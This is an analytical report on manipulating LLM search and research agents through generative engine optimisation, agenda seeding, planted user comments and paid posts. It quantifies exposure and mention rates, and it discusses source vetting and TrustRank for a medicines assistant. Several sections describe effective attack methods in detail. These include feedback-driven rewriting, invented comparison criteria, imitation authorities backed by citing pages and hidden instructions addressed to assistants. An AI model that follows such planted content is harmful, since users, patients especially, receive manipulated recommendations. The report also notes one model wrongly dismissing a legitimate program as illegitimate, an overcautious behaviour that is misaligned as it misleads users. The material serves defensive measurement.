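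(12 − 10) / (12 − 9.5) = 0.8

If a defence halves every effect of an attack, a lone attacker earns only 11, but retaliation also does less damage and leaves each seller with 9.75. The threshold is (11 − 10) / (11 − 9.75), which is still 0.8.

That result depends on attacks costing nothing. If each attack costs 1, the weakened attack brings no profit even in the first month. Hu therefore suggests making manipulation more expensive and rewarding publishers with a long record of honest behaviour. Raising the cost may be difficult because a language model can write persuasive text for almost nothing.

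The problem differs in medicine, because regulators and hospitals are unlikely to optimise their leaflets to compete with the seller's page. They would be like the honest seller who earns 8, and the patient would bear much of the loss.

### Does more access buy a stronger attack?

Researchers had tested different attacks with different products, instructions and scoring, so it was unclear which was strongest. In *GEO-BENCH*, Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 15 methods in the same way. (The benchmark is unrelated to Aggarwal and colleagues' similarly named question set.) The attacker could change the description of one item in a list of seven to ten. The team targeted each item in turn, for a total of 729 targets. They gave the ranking model each list in ten shuffled orders and took the target's median rank.

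Rank gain is the number of places an item rises, divided by the number of places between the bottom of the list and the top. In a list of ten, a gain of 0.1 is a little under one place. The table gives results for the main ranking model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Method | What the attacker can use | Rank gain | Targets moved to first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strings built from gradients (three methods) | The ranking model's weights | 0.013 to 0.031 | 0% to 10% |
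| Persuasive addition, written once | Nothing | 0.053 | 7% |
| Full rewrites (best six of ten styles) | Nothing | 0.079 to 0.125 | 9% to 22% |
| Branching search, as in Pfrommer and colleagues | Rankings from the deployed system | 0.179 | 24% |

Attackers who had the model's weights did worst, behind people who had never queried the model, probably because they tuned their strings under one set of ranking instructions and were tested under another. Ordinary persuasive prose survived that change better. Nimase and colleagues didn't test a gradient attacker who knew the operator's instructions, and such an attacker might do much better.

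Feedback on rankings mattered more than access to the model's weights. The branching search and the one-off addition used the same model to write their text, but the search also received feedback on how each attempt ranked, and it gained more than three times as much. It needed an average of only 74 ranking runs per target. The public can query the medicines assistant, so an attacker could get similar feedback from it unless the operator limits or notices the repeated queries.

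These effects are modest. Even the branching search moved an item up only about one and a half places in a list of ten, and its lead over the best rewrite was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. No method gained more than 0.099 on GPT-4o-mini, the most resistant of the four language models tested. All four models are old, and the effects could be larger or smaller on current ones.

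The rewriting styles came from C-SEO Bench, where they had mostly failed. GEO-BENCH relied mainly on product lists and reworded the questions, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but the contrast is a reason to be careful with both. The scoring method can matter more than the attack. When Nimase and colleagues scored texts from one gradient method with that method's own script, the average gain was 0.25, but the same texts gained 0.05 under the shared rules.

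The team also tried a re-ranker that scores each item separately instead of reading the whole list. Adding quotations lowered an item's rank with this re-ranker, although it had raised the item's rank with all four language models. A summary written for a language model, placed at the top of the description, gave the largest rise. An attacker who optimises a page for the model that writes the answer may therefore lower its rank at the re-ranking stage, as in SAGEO Arena.

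Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*, report far larger effects with a method called CORE. They gave lists of ten Amazon search results to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok-3, and tried to promote the last product on each list. Without added text, that product had almost no chance of rising, because the models largely kept the order they were given. The researchers then added text to the product's entry, checked the new ranking and revised the text. Some versions imitated a shopper's reasoning and others a customer's review. With the best strategy, the product came first in 80.3% of trials and reached the top five in 91.4%.

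Differences in set-up probably explain much of the gap between 80.3% and GEO-BENCH's 24%. Jin and colleagues always started with the last product, while GEO-BENCH shuffled the lists and included items that already ranked well. Martinez adds that CORE tests whether a model reorders a list it already has, not whether a search would find the product. The baseline may be the more useful result for an operator, because if models mostly keep the order they receive, someone who manipulates the search ranking also manipulates much of the answer.

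*When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of deployed systems in which the search back-end removed classical spam, but manipulation aimed at the answering model still worked. This fits the history of web search, in which engineers have spent decades learning to recognise stuffed keywords and link farms. A clear page with quotations and statistics, however, looks like the kind of page they want to rank highly. A rewritten page can also keep all its original facts. GEO-BENCH's filters missed many of the effective edits.

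### Agenda seeding

A page can promote a product without praising or even naming it. Luo and colleagues devised an attack on deep-research agents that does this, called agenda seeding. The attacker invents a criterion for comparing products and claims that most reviewers overlook it. Other pages then report that the attacker's product leads on that criterion.

The team built a small offline web covering 20 kinds of consumer product, with five invented brands of each. They fixed every brand's scores on four ordinary criteria. The correct choice was the brand that led on three of these criteria, and the attacker's product was third best. Each kind of product had 18 honest pages, or six in a sparser version. A simple research agent ran three rounds of searches and wrote a short report that named a top pick.

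The attacker could add three pages, each on a new site. For portable power stations, one page was a buying guide that recommended the same products as everyone else but included a passage about the made-up "Transient Load Stability Index". The guide never mentioned the attacker's product. The other two pages, a laboratory report and a technical explainer, gave that product a wide lead on the index.

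For comparison, the team tried three ordinary GEO pages that called the product the best overall, both with and without an added instruction telling AI assistants to recommend it. Each percentage below comes from 100 runs spread over Qwen3.8-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi-K3.

| Planted pages | Attacker's product is top pick (18 honest pages) | Attacker's product is top pick (6 honest pages) | Best product is top pick (18 honest pages) | Best product is top pick (6 honest pages) |
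|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GEO | 0% | 6% | 98% | 93% |
| GEO with an instruction | 5% | 1% | 94% | 98% |
| Agenda seeding | 16% | 28% | 80% | 64% |

The agents read the GEO pages in every run and cited them in nearly all, but rarely followed them because the honest pages contradicted them. No honest page mentioned the invented index, so none contradicted it. The attacker had created a data void inside a well-covered subject. At least 96% of the reports mentioned the index, and in most runs the agent searched for it by name.

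Models could mention the index in their reports without choosing the attacker's product. With six honest pages, DeepSeek mentioned the index in every report but chose the product in 7.5% of runs, compared with 47.5% for Qwen. A model can still accept a bad criterion even if it resists obvious promotion.

Systems that search only once may also be vulnerable to the attack. With a single round of searches, its success rate on Qwen and DeepSeek fell from 12.5% to 6.2%, but the experiment was too small to confirm the difference. When honest pages were scarce, the first round usually found the attacker's reports without help from the buying guide.

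The experiment used keyword search, a few hundred machine-written pages and an agent much simpler than the commercial ones. It shows that the attack can work, but not how often it would succeed on the real web.

The capsule's seller could try something similar with "morning clarity". If enough pages present that as the test of a good sleep aid, the assistant may compare products by how alert people feel in the morning and give little space to drug interactions.

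### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

A hospital that adds a cited statistic, a pharmacist's quotation and a clear heading to its page on herbal interactions is practising generative engine optimisation (GEO), and this may make patients safer. A company selling herbal capsules can use the same techniques. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* that honest and malicious optimisers both aim to appear in the answer, but differ in whether they stay within what is true and verifiable. Fabricated statistics, fake endorsements and commands to the model break those limits.

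Li, Shao and colleagues define an attack by its malicious purpose instead, which an operator can rarely establish. Martinez proposes four tests that mostly avoid the question of motive, and a page must pass them all:

- The facts and their qualifications remain true.
- Readers can verify the statistics, reviews and references.
- The page informs the reader and gives the model no hidden commands.
- The publisher discloses any commercial purpose and represents competitors fairly.

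A made-up customer review or index fails these tests. But if the seller runs a real study of morning alertness, reports it accurately and signs the page, that page could pass all four tests and still draw the answer away from drug interactions. A truthful page from the seller that never mentions blood thinners could do the same.

The tests measure the publisher's conduct, but an operator is responsible for what the reader ends up believing. In medicine or finance, a better standard is whether the reader would still accept the answer after learning who wrote the sources, what they left out and why the answer used that criterion. Only someone who knows the subject can apply this standard, so it can't be used on every page. Crude automatic substitutes would do harm. Martinez warns that strict filters against promotion could penalise small firms that describe their products honestly, and a filter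 that demoted pages for using statistics and quotations would also demote the hospital's page.

Disclosure is a more modest remedy. Wen and colleagues want AI services to label answers that rely on commercially connected sources, which can be identified by clear signals such as affiliate links and sponsorship tags. They recommend labelling only the clear cases, in response to the objection that labels will sometimes be wrong and may reduce trust in accurate answers. But sellers who hide a commercial connection will also leave out the tag, so the labels would mostly apply to those who advertise openly.

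Even if the seller discloses at the foot of the page that it makes the capsule, the assistant may repeat the page's claims without that disclosure. The operator can prevent this by having the assistant name the publisher beside each claim.

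## Estimating how often planted content reaches answers

An operator can measure PoisonedRAG's two conditions, retrieval and influence on the answer, as separate steps. The exposure rate is the share of runs in which a search returns planted content to the system. The mention rate is the share of answers that repeat the planted claim or name. If the claim never appears without exposure, then:

mention rate = exposure rate × mention rate given exposure

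Many published figures cover only one of the two steps. PoisonedRAG's 97% is close to the rate at which answers mention planted content once it has been retrieved, because nearly every retrieved passage was planted. An operator who read it as the share of everyday answers at risk could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

The equation needs a correction when the planted name is real, because a real brand of sleep capsule appears in some answers even without an attack. If the brand appears in 12% of answers normally and 20% after someone plants a page, the attack accounts for only 8 percentage points. Researchers usually avoid this problem by inventing a name.

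### A comment on a page that agents already read

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) measured both steps in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*. Their attacker adds a comment to a page of user-generated content (UGC), a page that ordinary account holders can write on, such as a Reddit thread or a Wikipedia article.

The Cornell Tech team gave three open-source research agents 176 questions on 11 topics, including cancelling a cable contract and choosing antivirus software. The agents wrote their own search queries but kept retrieving the same pages of user-generated content. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products.

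For each agent and topic, the team picked the UGC page that the agent retrieved most often. Whenever a search returned that page, their software extended the result's snippet with about 13 words promoting an invented product or service. The team published nothing on the real web. GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, wrote the reports.

| Agent | Exposure rate | Mention rate given exposure | Mention rate |
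|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

For Co-STORM, multiplying the exposure rate by the mention rate given exposure gives 0.606 × 0.506 = 0.307, so about 31% of all its reports named the invented product. The paper's abstract gives 38–51% as the share of reports that cited the planted text, but the results show that this range is the share of exposed reports that named the product. Across all runs, 22% to 37% of reports named the product, and 34% to 61% cited the page.

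Citation rates and mention rates can differ a lot. When a search returned the altered page, Co-STORM always cited it but named the product only about half the time. On the cable questions, the mention rate varied with the length of the planted text. With eight words, Co-STORM still cited the page every time a search returned it but named the product in only 15% of those runs. With about 21 words, it named the product every time.

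The results also varied by subject. Once exposed to the planted content, Co-STORM named the invented brunch restaurant in 89% of reports, but the invented product in the comparison topic in only 14%. STORM never named the invented cryptocurrency. The two supplement topics, muscle gain and weight loss, had almost no exposure because the agents rarely retrieved the same UGC page for more than one question. On that evidence, the medicines assistant's supplement questions would seem fairly safe from planted content.

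A second test gave a less comforting result. After a draft of the paper became public, moderators of supplement forums acknowledged that people were already attempting such attacks. Zhang and colleagues then took 460 questions from Reddit forums on supplements, peptides and "biohacking". They kept questions from people who were deciding whether to take something, and only where good evidence about the substance was thin or absent. The planted text recommended a compound that doesn't exist. It reached Co-STORM in 99 runs, and 46 reports named the compound:

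99/460 × 46/99 = 21.5% × 46.5% = 10.0%

The mention rate given exposure was close to the earlier 50.6%, so almost all the drop from 30.7% to 10.0% came from the search step. Exposure was still far higher than expected from the muscle and weight-loss questions. An operator therefore can't assume that an exposure rate from one set of questions applies to another, even on the same subject.

If the 10% applied to the medicines assistant's 500 supplement questions a month, about 50 answers would name the compound. Sampling error alone gives a 95% range of 7.6% to 13.1%, or 38 to 66 answers. A bigger source of doubt is that the health service's users may not ask the kind of question that people ask on Reddit. Questions that began as Reddit posts may also be more likely than others to retrieve Reddit pages.

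A real attacker would face obstacles that the experiment left out. The comment would have to survive moderation, enter the search index, and appear in the snippet. The search engine chooses the snippet, and most comments in a long thread never appear in one. Suppose, for illustration, that half of such comments survive and that searches show 40% of the survivors to the agent. Exposure in the supplement test would fall from 21.5% to 4.3%, and the mention rate would fall to 2%, or ten answers a month.

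The team also chose each page from the agents' own searches on the test questions. An attacker has to guess what users will ask and would probably choose less effective pages. In another version, the agents received whole Reddit threads with a longer planted text at the end, which removes the doubt about snippets. In that version, the mention rate given exposure was 30% to 53%, and the overall mention rate was 18% to 31%. The team still did not test the effect of moderation.

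For commercial research agents, the team could count only citations. UGC made up 12.1% of the citations from Gemini Deep Research but 0.4% (three of 748) of those from OpenAI's Deep Research. These figures are lower limits on what the agents retrieved, because an agent can read a page without citing it. The team did not test the attack on these agents because that would have meant posting false content publicly, which it considered unethical.

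### Posting on the live web

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University in Shanghai did post publicly, on harmless subjects, and deleted the posts afterwards. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* covers ten AI search services: ChatGPT, Google AI, Grok, Perplexity and six Chinese services. The researchers first asked each service 120 questions and recorded 17,211 citations. The 20 most-cited sites accounted for 20.5% of DeepSeek's citations and 70.8% of those from Baidu's Wenxin. On average, eight of a service's ten most-cited sites accepted posts from ordinary users.

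The team then measured how hard it was to post. On each of 22 publishing platforms, they tried to open three accounts and publish up to 20 harmless test posts from each. Fifteen platforms had low or medium barriers to both opening an account and posting. On 18, review took minutes or caused no visible delay. Reddit is prominent in AI citations but was relatively hard to post on. Anyone with an email address can join, but communities require a record of well-received posts and are strict about deleting posts. Toutiao, a Chinese news platform, required at least 1,000 followers, and Yahoo took articles only from partner media.

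In the main experiment, the team published articles on nine platforms about an invented technical concept, an opinion in a technology debate and an invented product. Each article contained markers, which were distinctive phrases or numbers that would identify it in an answer. The team then asked all ten services the same questions every day. Within seven days, eight of the ten had cited the invented concept. Of the 1,004 responses that week, 17.5% cited one of the articles and 7.5% repeated a marker.

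Much higher rates appear if the count for each service starts on the day it first cited an article on that subject.

| Subject | Responses counted | Cited an article | Repeated a marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 205 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented product | 85 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Opinion | 85 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

The table covers only 375 of the 1,004 responses, and none of the other 629 cited an article. This method excludes every service that never cited the subject, so every remaining service has at least one citation. Tencent's Yuanbao had a 100% rate on the invented concept, but that came from five responses, none of which repeated a marker. The higher rates help in judging how long a page keeps appearing once a service has found it, but the 17.5% and 7.5% rates are the better guide to a user's risk during the first week.

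These rates don't correspond exactly to the terms in the decomposition, because outsiders can't see which pages a live service retrieved but didn't use. Dividing 7.5% by 17.5% doesn't yield the mention rate given exposure, because the model may have read some articles without citing them, and a marker can appear in an answer that cites none of the articles.

Dilution of new posts by existing coverage would explain the low rates for the opinion. Liu and colleagues caution that the subjects also differed in other ways, including what the questions asked for. They repeated the experiment with ten more invented subjects, such as products, places and foods, and published only three posts on each. Of 2,100 responses, 32.4% cited a post and 28.8% repeated a marker, though for one subject no response did either. Rates for subjects that nobody else has written about can therefore be higher than the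 earlier 7.5%.

The choice of platform mattered more than the number of posts. The team wrote five pairs of matching articles about obscure places, putting one article of each pair on a platform that the services often cited and the other on a platform that they rarely or never cited. The article on the often-cited platform always appeared in answers first. The best of the other platforms needed 20 posts before any service used one, and no service cited any of the 40 posts on a self-hosted blog within a week. The capsule's seller might do better with one article on an often-cited platform than with its own new website.

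The team deleted all the articles after 11 days, but ByteDance's Doubao service was still citing the invented concept during the next four days of checks. A health service that gets a false page removed should keep testing the related question to see whether the false content still appears in answers.

Companies already sell this kind of placement. Liu and colleagues paid one vendor $14 to promote an invented medical-imaging technique called PedoSAT. Within 28 minutes, the vendor had put 13 posts on five platforms. An hour later, Doubao cited one of them and repeated its markers. This single purchase shows that planted content can reach an answer for little money, but it can't show how often that happens.

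The team avoided health, finance and politics for ethical reasons. (PedoSAT made no health claim.) The services may treat medical questions more strictly, and for many of those questions a planted page would compete with official leaflets, though it might have very little competition on an obscure supplement.

### What models recommend after reading planted pages

A researcher can study the second step alone by ensuring that the model is shown planted content. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) replaced between one and three of ten real search results with planted ones. They tested 13 models on 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. They counted an attack as successful only if the answer recommended the attacker's product or service, a stricter standard than a mention.

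The success rate ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash, with an average of 13.4%. The form of the planted material also made a large difference:

| Planted material | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in a page | 0.3% |
| One page that imitates an institution | 14.2% |
| Three pages that seem to agree independently | 24.8% |
| An imitation authority, plus two pages that cite it | 37.2% |

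On Gemini 3 Flash, attacks that relied on apparent agreement between sources succeeded in 39% of cases with one planted source, 55% with two and 77% with three. Repeating the same source or changing its position among the ten results made little difference. The vendor who sold 13 posts on five platforms was offering roughly the set of seemingly independent pages that this kind of attack needs.

Some answers shifted towards the attacker's claim without recommending anything. When the planted pages cited one another, 15.0% of the answers from failed attacks were still noticeably closer to that claim than answers to the same questions without planted pages. A tester who counts only recommendations would miss these shifts.

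Resistance also had a downside. In a side test without any attack, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered questions about add-ons for OpenClaw, a real AI assistant program, and in eight of ten cases denied that the program or its add-ons were legitimate. An assistant this suspicious might also warn people against a good medicine.

GPT-5.4-mini drafted the planted pages and judged the answers, and it was also one of the models tested, scoring 0.8%. A second judge from another company agreed with it on a sample, but Chen and colleagues didn't re-judge every case. Newer models have appeared since, so the ranking will have changed.

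A test by the marketing firm Fractl produced far higher rates. It placed an invented company beside five real competitors in simulated search results. ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports that six of nine models recommended the invented company in 94% to 100% of runs, and that only Claude Fable 5 consistently left it out and explained why. Both tests showed models the planted content in every run, so their results differ only in the second step, how often models used that content in their answers. That difference probably comes as much from the questions and the scoring as from the models.

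An exposure rate can be multiplied by a success rate only if both come from the same planted text, the same questions and the same system. Multiplying the 21.5% exposure rate from the Cornell supplement test by the 31.4% success rate for Gemini 3 Flash gives about 7%. That is not the rate for any real attack, because the first figure is for a few words on a Reddit page and the second is for whole planted results near the top of the list.

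### Press and company tests of live services

In the best-known demonstration, BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain published one article, "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs", on his personal website, which gets little traffic. He explains in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that the article cited a recent contest in South Dakota. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini then told people about his talent for eating hot dogs. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that the trick took about 20 minutes and that hardly anyone searches for the subject.

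Differences in setup may explain why Germain succeeded while the 40 blog posts in the Fudan experiment earned no citation. His site already existed and his question had no other answer, whereas the blog posts competed with an article on a better-placed platform. Neither result gives a rate for personal websites in general.

Companies can use the same trick by publishing a list of the best firms in their trade that includes themselves. BGR's *You Can Easily Trick AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT And Gemini* describes consultants who spread such posts across many sites, and mentions hair-transplant clinics and gold-investment sellers among the examples the BBC found. BGR also cites a December 2025 study by Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing software. In that study, ChatGPT relied on blogs and online lists about 67% of the time when asked for recommendations, and Ahrefs classed a third of those as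 coming from low-authority sites.

The 67% measures dependence on a type of page, not manipulation. Many such lists are honest, and a firm that ranks itself first may be right. Still, the figure suggests that a seller trying to influence answers would target these lists. An operator can check its own logs for lists written by a company that appears on them.

Ahrefs also tried to damage a brand instead of promoting one. It invented a company, gave it an official page of questions and answers, and published a false investigation of it on Medium, an open blogging platform. *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results* reports that five services, including Gemini, Perplexity and Copilot, repeated the Medium article's false details instead of the official page's information. Another model did not make anything up but never used the official page either. Ahrefs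 had a commercial reason to publicise the result, and the invented company had no existing reputation to counter the false claims.

A November 2026 test of scam shops comes closer to ordinary use, because nobody planted content for it. The company Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity questions about 151 brands, such as where to buy their products and whether they had regional websites. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) summarises the findings, which The Verge published. Sites that impersonated real shops, revived defunct ones or sold knock-offs appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that showed such a site, 57% recommended it, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned against it.

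These rates count answers after any filtering by the services, so we can't use them to work out how often a service retrieved a scam shop and rejected it. We also can't tell from them whether the scammers were targeting chatbots or only ordinary search. The rates also depend on which questions were asked, since questions about regional websites drew more risky answers than others, and small brands fared worse than large ones.

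Some scams depend on the real source disappearing. In an earlier case, which Android Authority relayed from The Guardian, scammers copied the website of Russell & Bromley, a British shoe retailer that had stopped trading independently, and ChatGPT led shoppers to the copies. People still searched for the well-known name, but the obvious correct result was gone. A medicines assistant could face the same problem when a manufacturer closes or a health agency changes its web address.

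### The dispute over the Pravda network

Rates from political audits vary even more. The Pravda network is a large group of pro-Kremlin websites with few readers. The Decoder reports that one of them gets fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. Some researchers suspect that the network publishes in bulk mainly to make language models repeat its claims, a practice they call "LLM grooming". They set out their case in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

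In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories spread by the Moscow-based Pravda network, which had published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, report that the chatbots repeated the false claims in 33% of responses, debunked them in 48%, and gave no clear answer in 18%. NewsGuard didn't publish results for individual chatbots, according to Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives*, so readers can't check whether a few of them accounted for most of the failures.

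A university team got very different results a few weeks later. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, four times in each city, producing 416 responses. Only 21 responses (5%) supported a false claim. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 34 responses (8%), and only four of those used the link to support the claim.

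All 34 links came from narrow prompts. Five prompts taken from NewsGuard produced 14, and five the team modelled on obscure Pravda stories produced 20. Three prompts about widely debunked claims produced none. The team concluded that data voids explained the links and that there was little sign of successful grooming.

The two audits' results differ partly because they measured different things. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, for not publishing all of them, and for counting some answers that repeated a claim in order to flag it as false. The chatbots and dates also differed, and companies may have fixed some failures after the bad publicity. In a later informal check published by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), ChatGPT and Copilot rejected both of the NewsGuard claims put to them.

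The lower figures are also somewhat suspect, because they average over four quite different systems. Nearly all the Pravda links came from Copilot, which gave 104 of the 416 responses. If Copilot gave almost all of the 34 responses with such links, it linked to Pravda in close to a third of its answers. Gemini supported false claims most often, in 13.5% of its responses. The overall 5% and 8% would therefore be of little use to an operator choosing between these systems.

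Most of the false answers can't be traced to Pravda either. Of the 21 that supported a claim, 17 didn't cite a Pravda link as support. Those claims could have come from training data, other websites or the wording of the prompt, and the study couldn't determine which.

Grooming and data voids may also be part of the same process. In *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) mentions research suggesting that hostile states may be targeting data voids. Lawfare describes a less direct route, in which a story spreads through fringe sites until searches for its particular phrases return little else. Alyukov and colleagues accept that people can create voids on purpose, but their evidence is stronger on where the failures happen than on whether anyone intended them.

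They are persuasive on that narrower point, and the Fudan results fit, since invented subjects did much better than an opinion that people had already discussed. An operator should therefore find out how many of its users' questions fall into voids. General statistics won't help much with this. BGR repeats Google's estimate that about 15% of its searches in 2025 were new, but a new search often just rewords an old question.

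### Measuring exposure on an operator's own questions

An operator that runs its own retrieval can record every passage that reaches the model, which outside researchers can't do with a commercial service. It should start with real questions from its users, with personal details removed, and sample each subject separately, because a random sample of 400 questions to the medicines assistant would include only about 20 on supplements. Each question should be run several times, since results vary between runs, but three runs of one question count as one question when the operator calculates the margin of error.

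Before planting anything, the operator can mark which retrieved pages a stranger could write to and count how often each is retrieved. Zhang and colleagues call the share of questions that retrieve a page its recurrence. If one forum thread appears for 90 of 400 supplement questions, a comment there could reach at most 22.5% of them. The operator can also use the retrieval logs to find likely data voids, which are questions where every retrieved page comes from the seller or from unknown authors.

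The next step is a trial attack in a private copy of the system, along the lines of the Cornell software, which adds text to a page only when a search returns it. The text should promote an invented name, so that any mention must come from the test. The operator then counts exposures and mentions for each subject. Suppose the medicines assistant's trial gives these invented results, with one counted run per question:

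| Subject | Questions tested | Exposed | Mentioned | Mention rate | Answers affected per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplements | 400 | 80 | 32 | 8% | 40 of 500 |
| Prescription and pharmacy medicines | 400 | 4 | 1 | 0.25% | 24 of 9,500 |

For supplements, exposure is 20% and the mention rate given exposure is 40%. The operator could halve the 40 affected answers by halving either rate. Exposure depends on the search and its sources, while the mention rate depends on the model and its instructions.

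The total of 64 answers is uncertain, mostly because of the other medicines, even though supplements are much riskier per question. The 95% range is about 29 to 55 answers a month for supplements and about 4 to 133 for the other medicines, where a rate based on a single mention is applied to 9,500 questions. Extra testing should therefore start with the other medicines. Even if a test of 400 questions found no mentions, a rate of up to about 0.75% would still be possible, or about 70 answers a month.

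All the numbers in the table are for cases where someone has already planted the text and it has stayed up, so the trial measures only how vulnerable the assistant is. To estimate how many attacks are under way, someone who knows the subject has to read a sample of the pages that the assistant retrieved for real users and look for planted claims. If a pharmacist checks the pages retrieved for 300 randomly chosen supplement questions and finds no planted claims, the true share could still be as high as 1%, or five questions a month.

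An operator that buys search from another company may see only the final citations. It can measure how often answers mention or cite a planted claim, but not how often the search returned one that the answer left out. If the mention rate rises after a model update, the operator can't tell whether the search is returning more planted pages or the model has become more likely to repeat their claims. The contract should therefore require the supplier to provide the retrieved passages with each answer.

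## Judging which sources to trust

An operator that can see which passages reach its model can start to judge their sources. Source vetting means deciding, before or during retrieval, whether the answer should draw on a source. The decision depends mostly on who controls the page, because control is harder to fake than good writing.

For the medicines assistant, three invented pages about the herbal sleep capsule might compare like this:

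| Question | Regulator's leaflet | Sponsored article on a newspaper's site | Forum reply by a pharmacist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can publish there? | The regulator's staff | Advertisers, through the sales team | Any account holder |
| Who reviews and corrects it? | Assessors, who date each revision | Perhaps nobody in the newsroom | Moderators and other users |
| Who pays? | The public, and drug companies through fees | The capsule's seller | Usually nobody |
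| How old is it? | Two years | One week | Six years |
| Where does its claim come from? | Trials and safety reports | The seller's press release | Experience, with no reference |

None of the three does well on every question. The regulator takes fees from companies it regulates, and its leaflet may predate a new safety warning. The pharmacist may be right. How often the operator should recheck a source also depends on who can publish there. A yearly check may be enough for a page that only a regulator's staff can edit. A page where anyone can post can change an hour after the check, and the Fudan team's posting tests give an idea of how easily.

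How quickly a site corrected a past mistake is a better test than its claim to review its content. To find out whether a publisher is paid for a page, the operator should check the links as well as the small print, since a shop link with a tracking code usually means that the publisher earns a commission. Publishers can put any date on a page. Language models tend to favour recent dates, so a seller has a reason to change the date without changing the text. Comparing the page with a saved copy would reveal this.

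### Ten pages and one press release

Suppose the seller issues a press release claiming that the capsule doesn't interact with blood thinners, and ten health sites publish it. An assistant that counts pages finds ten sources in agreement, even though all ten repeat the seller's claim.

Agreement between sites is much stronger evidence when each site has checked the claim separately. Suppose a claim is initially as likely to be true as false, and a site that checks for itself would publish it 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. If one such site publishes the claim, the odds that it is true rise to 4 to 1, or 80%. A second site that checks separately raises them to 16 to 1, or 94%, and ten raise them to about a million to one. But if one site checked and the other nine copied it, the odds are still 4 to 1, because the nine would have copied a mistake just as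 readily.

The press release is even weaker evidence. The seller would issue it whether or not the claim was true, so if none of the ten sites checked the claim, the odds stay at 1 to 1.

Counting independent sources requires tracing each claim to its origin. Shared quotations, the same odd error, publication within a few hours and a common owner all suggest copying. Different wording is weak evidence of independence, because a language model can reword a press release ten times in a minute. It helps to check whether each page contains evidence that the others lack, such as its own test or an interview. The most successful planted material in the 13-model test by Chen, Ren and colleagues was an imitation authority with two pages citing it, which would fail this check.

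Copying isn't a fault in itself. If forty hospitals reproduce a regulator's warning, they count as one source, but it is a good one. An assistant that rewarded only independent sources could rank two unrelated bloggers above the regulator.

### TrustRank

Nobody can vet the whole web by hand. In *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004) proposed checking a small number of sites and using links to judge others. This relies on the observation that the people who make good pages seldom link to bad ones, because they have little reason to.

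The method is PageRank with one change. The trust t of a page p is:

t(p) = c × [sum of t(q)/ω(q) over all pages q that link to p] + (1−c) × d(p)

Here ω(q) is the number of links on page q, and c is the damping factor, again 0.85. All trust enters through d(p). If a person has approved S seed pages, d(p) is 1/S for each seed and 0 for every other page. PageRank instead uses 1/N for every page, which link farms exploit.

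Trust fades with distance from a seed because each step removes 15% of it and each page divides the rest among its links. A seed with a trust of 0.1 and ten links passes 0.0085 to each page it links to. If those pages also have ten links each, each one passes about 0.0007 to every page it links to.

A seven-page example in the paper shows the method working and failing. Pages 1 to 4 are good and pages 5 to 7 are spam. The seeds are pages 2 and 4, which score 0.18 and 0.15. Page 4's only link goes to page 5, so page 5 receives 0.85 × 0.15, or about 0.13. This spam page therefore scores higher than page 3, a good page with 0.12. Page 1 is also good but scores 0 because no page links to it.

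The team then tried TrustRank on 31 million sites that the search engine AltaVista had collected by August 2003. To choose seeds, they ranked the sites by how much of the web a reader could reach from each through links, since a well-connected seed spreads trust further. Many of the top sites were spam, partly because spammers had copied an entire web directory. After removing sites that no major directory listed, the team examined 1,250 by hand and kept 178, each with an identifiable organization in charge of its content, such as a university, government office or company.

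To test the scores, Gyöngyi judged a separate sample by hand and found 613 good sites and 135 spam sites. The team sorted sites by PageRank into 20 groups, each holding 5% of the total PageRank, and made TrustRank groups of the same sizes. Nearly 20% of the sampled sites in the second-highest PageRank group were spam, while the top five TrustRank groups contained almost no spam. But a cut-off after the tenth TrustRank group would have kept only 55% of the good sites in the sample, and 14% of the sites it kept would have been spam.

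More than 13 million sites had no incoming links and therefore no trust. This would be a problem for a local pharmacist with a good page that nobody has linked to. Wu, Goel and Davison add in *Topical TrustRank* that a seed set can leave out whole topics and that the method favours larger communities. They propose sorting the seeds by topic and calculating trust for each topic separately.

Gyöngyi and colleagues worried mainly that people would be tricked into linking to spam. One trick is a "honey pot", a set of useful pages with hidden links to spam. A bought link has the same effect, because the formula doesn't account for why a link exists.

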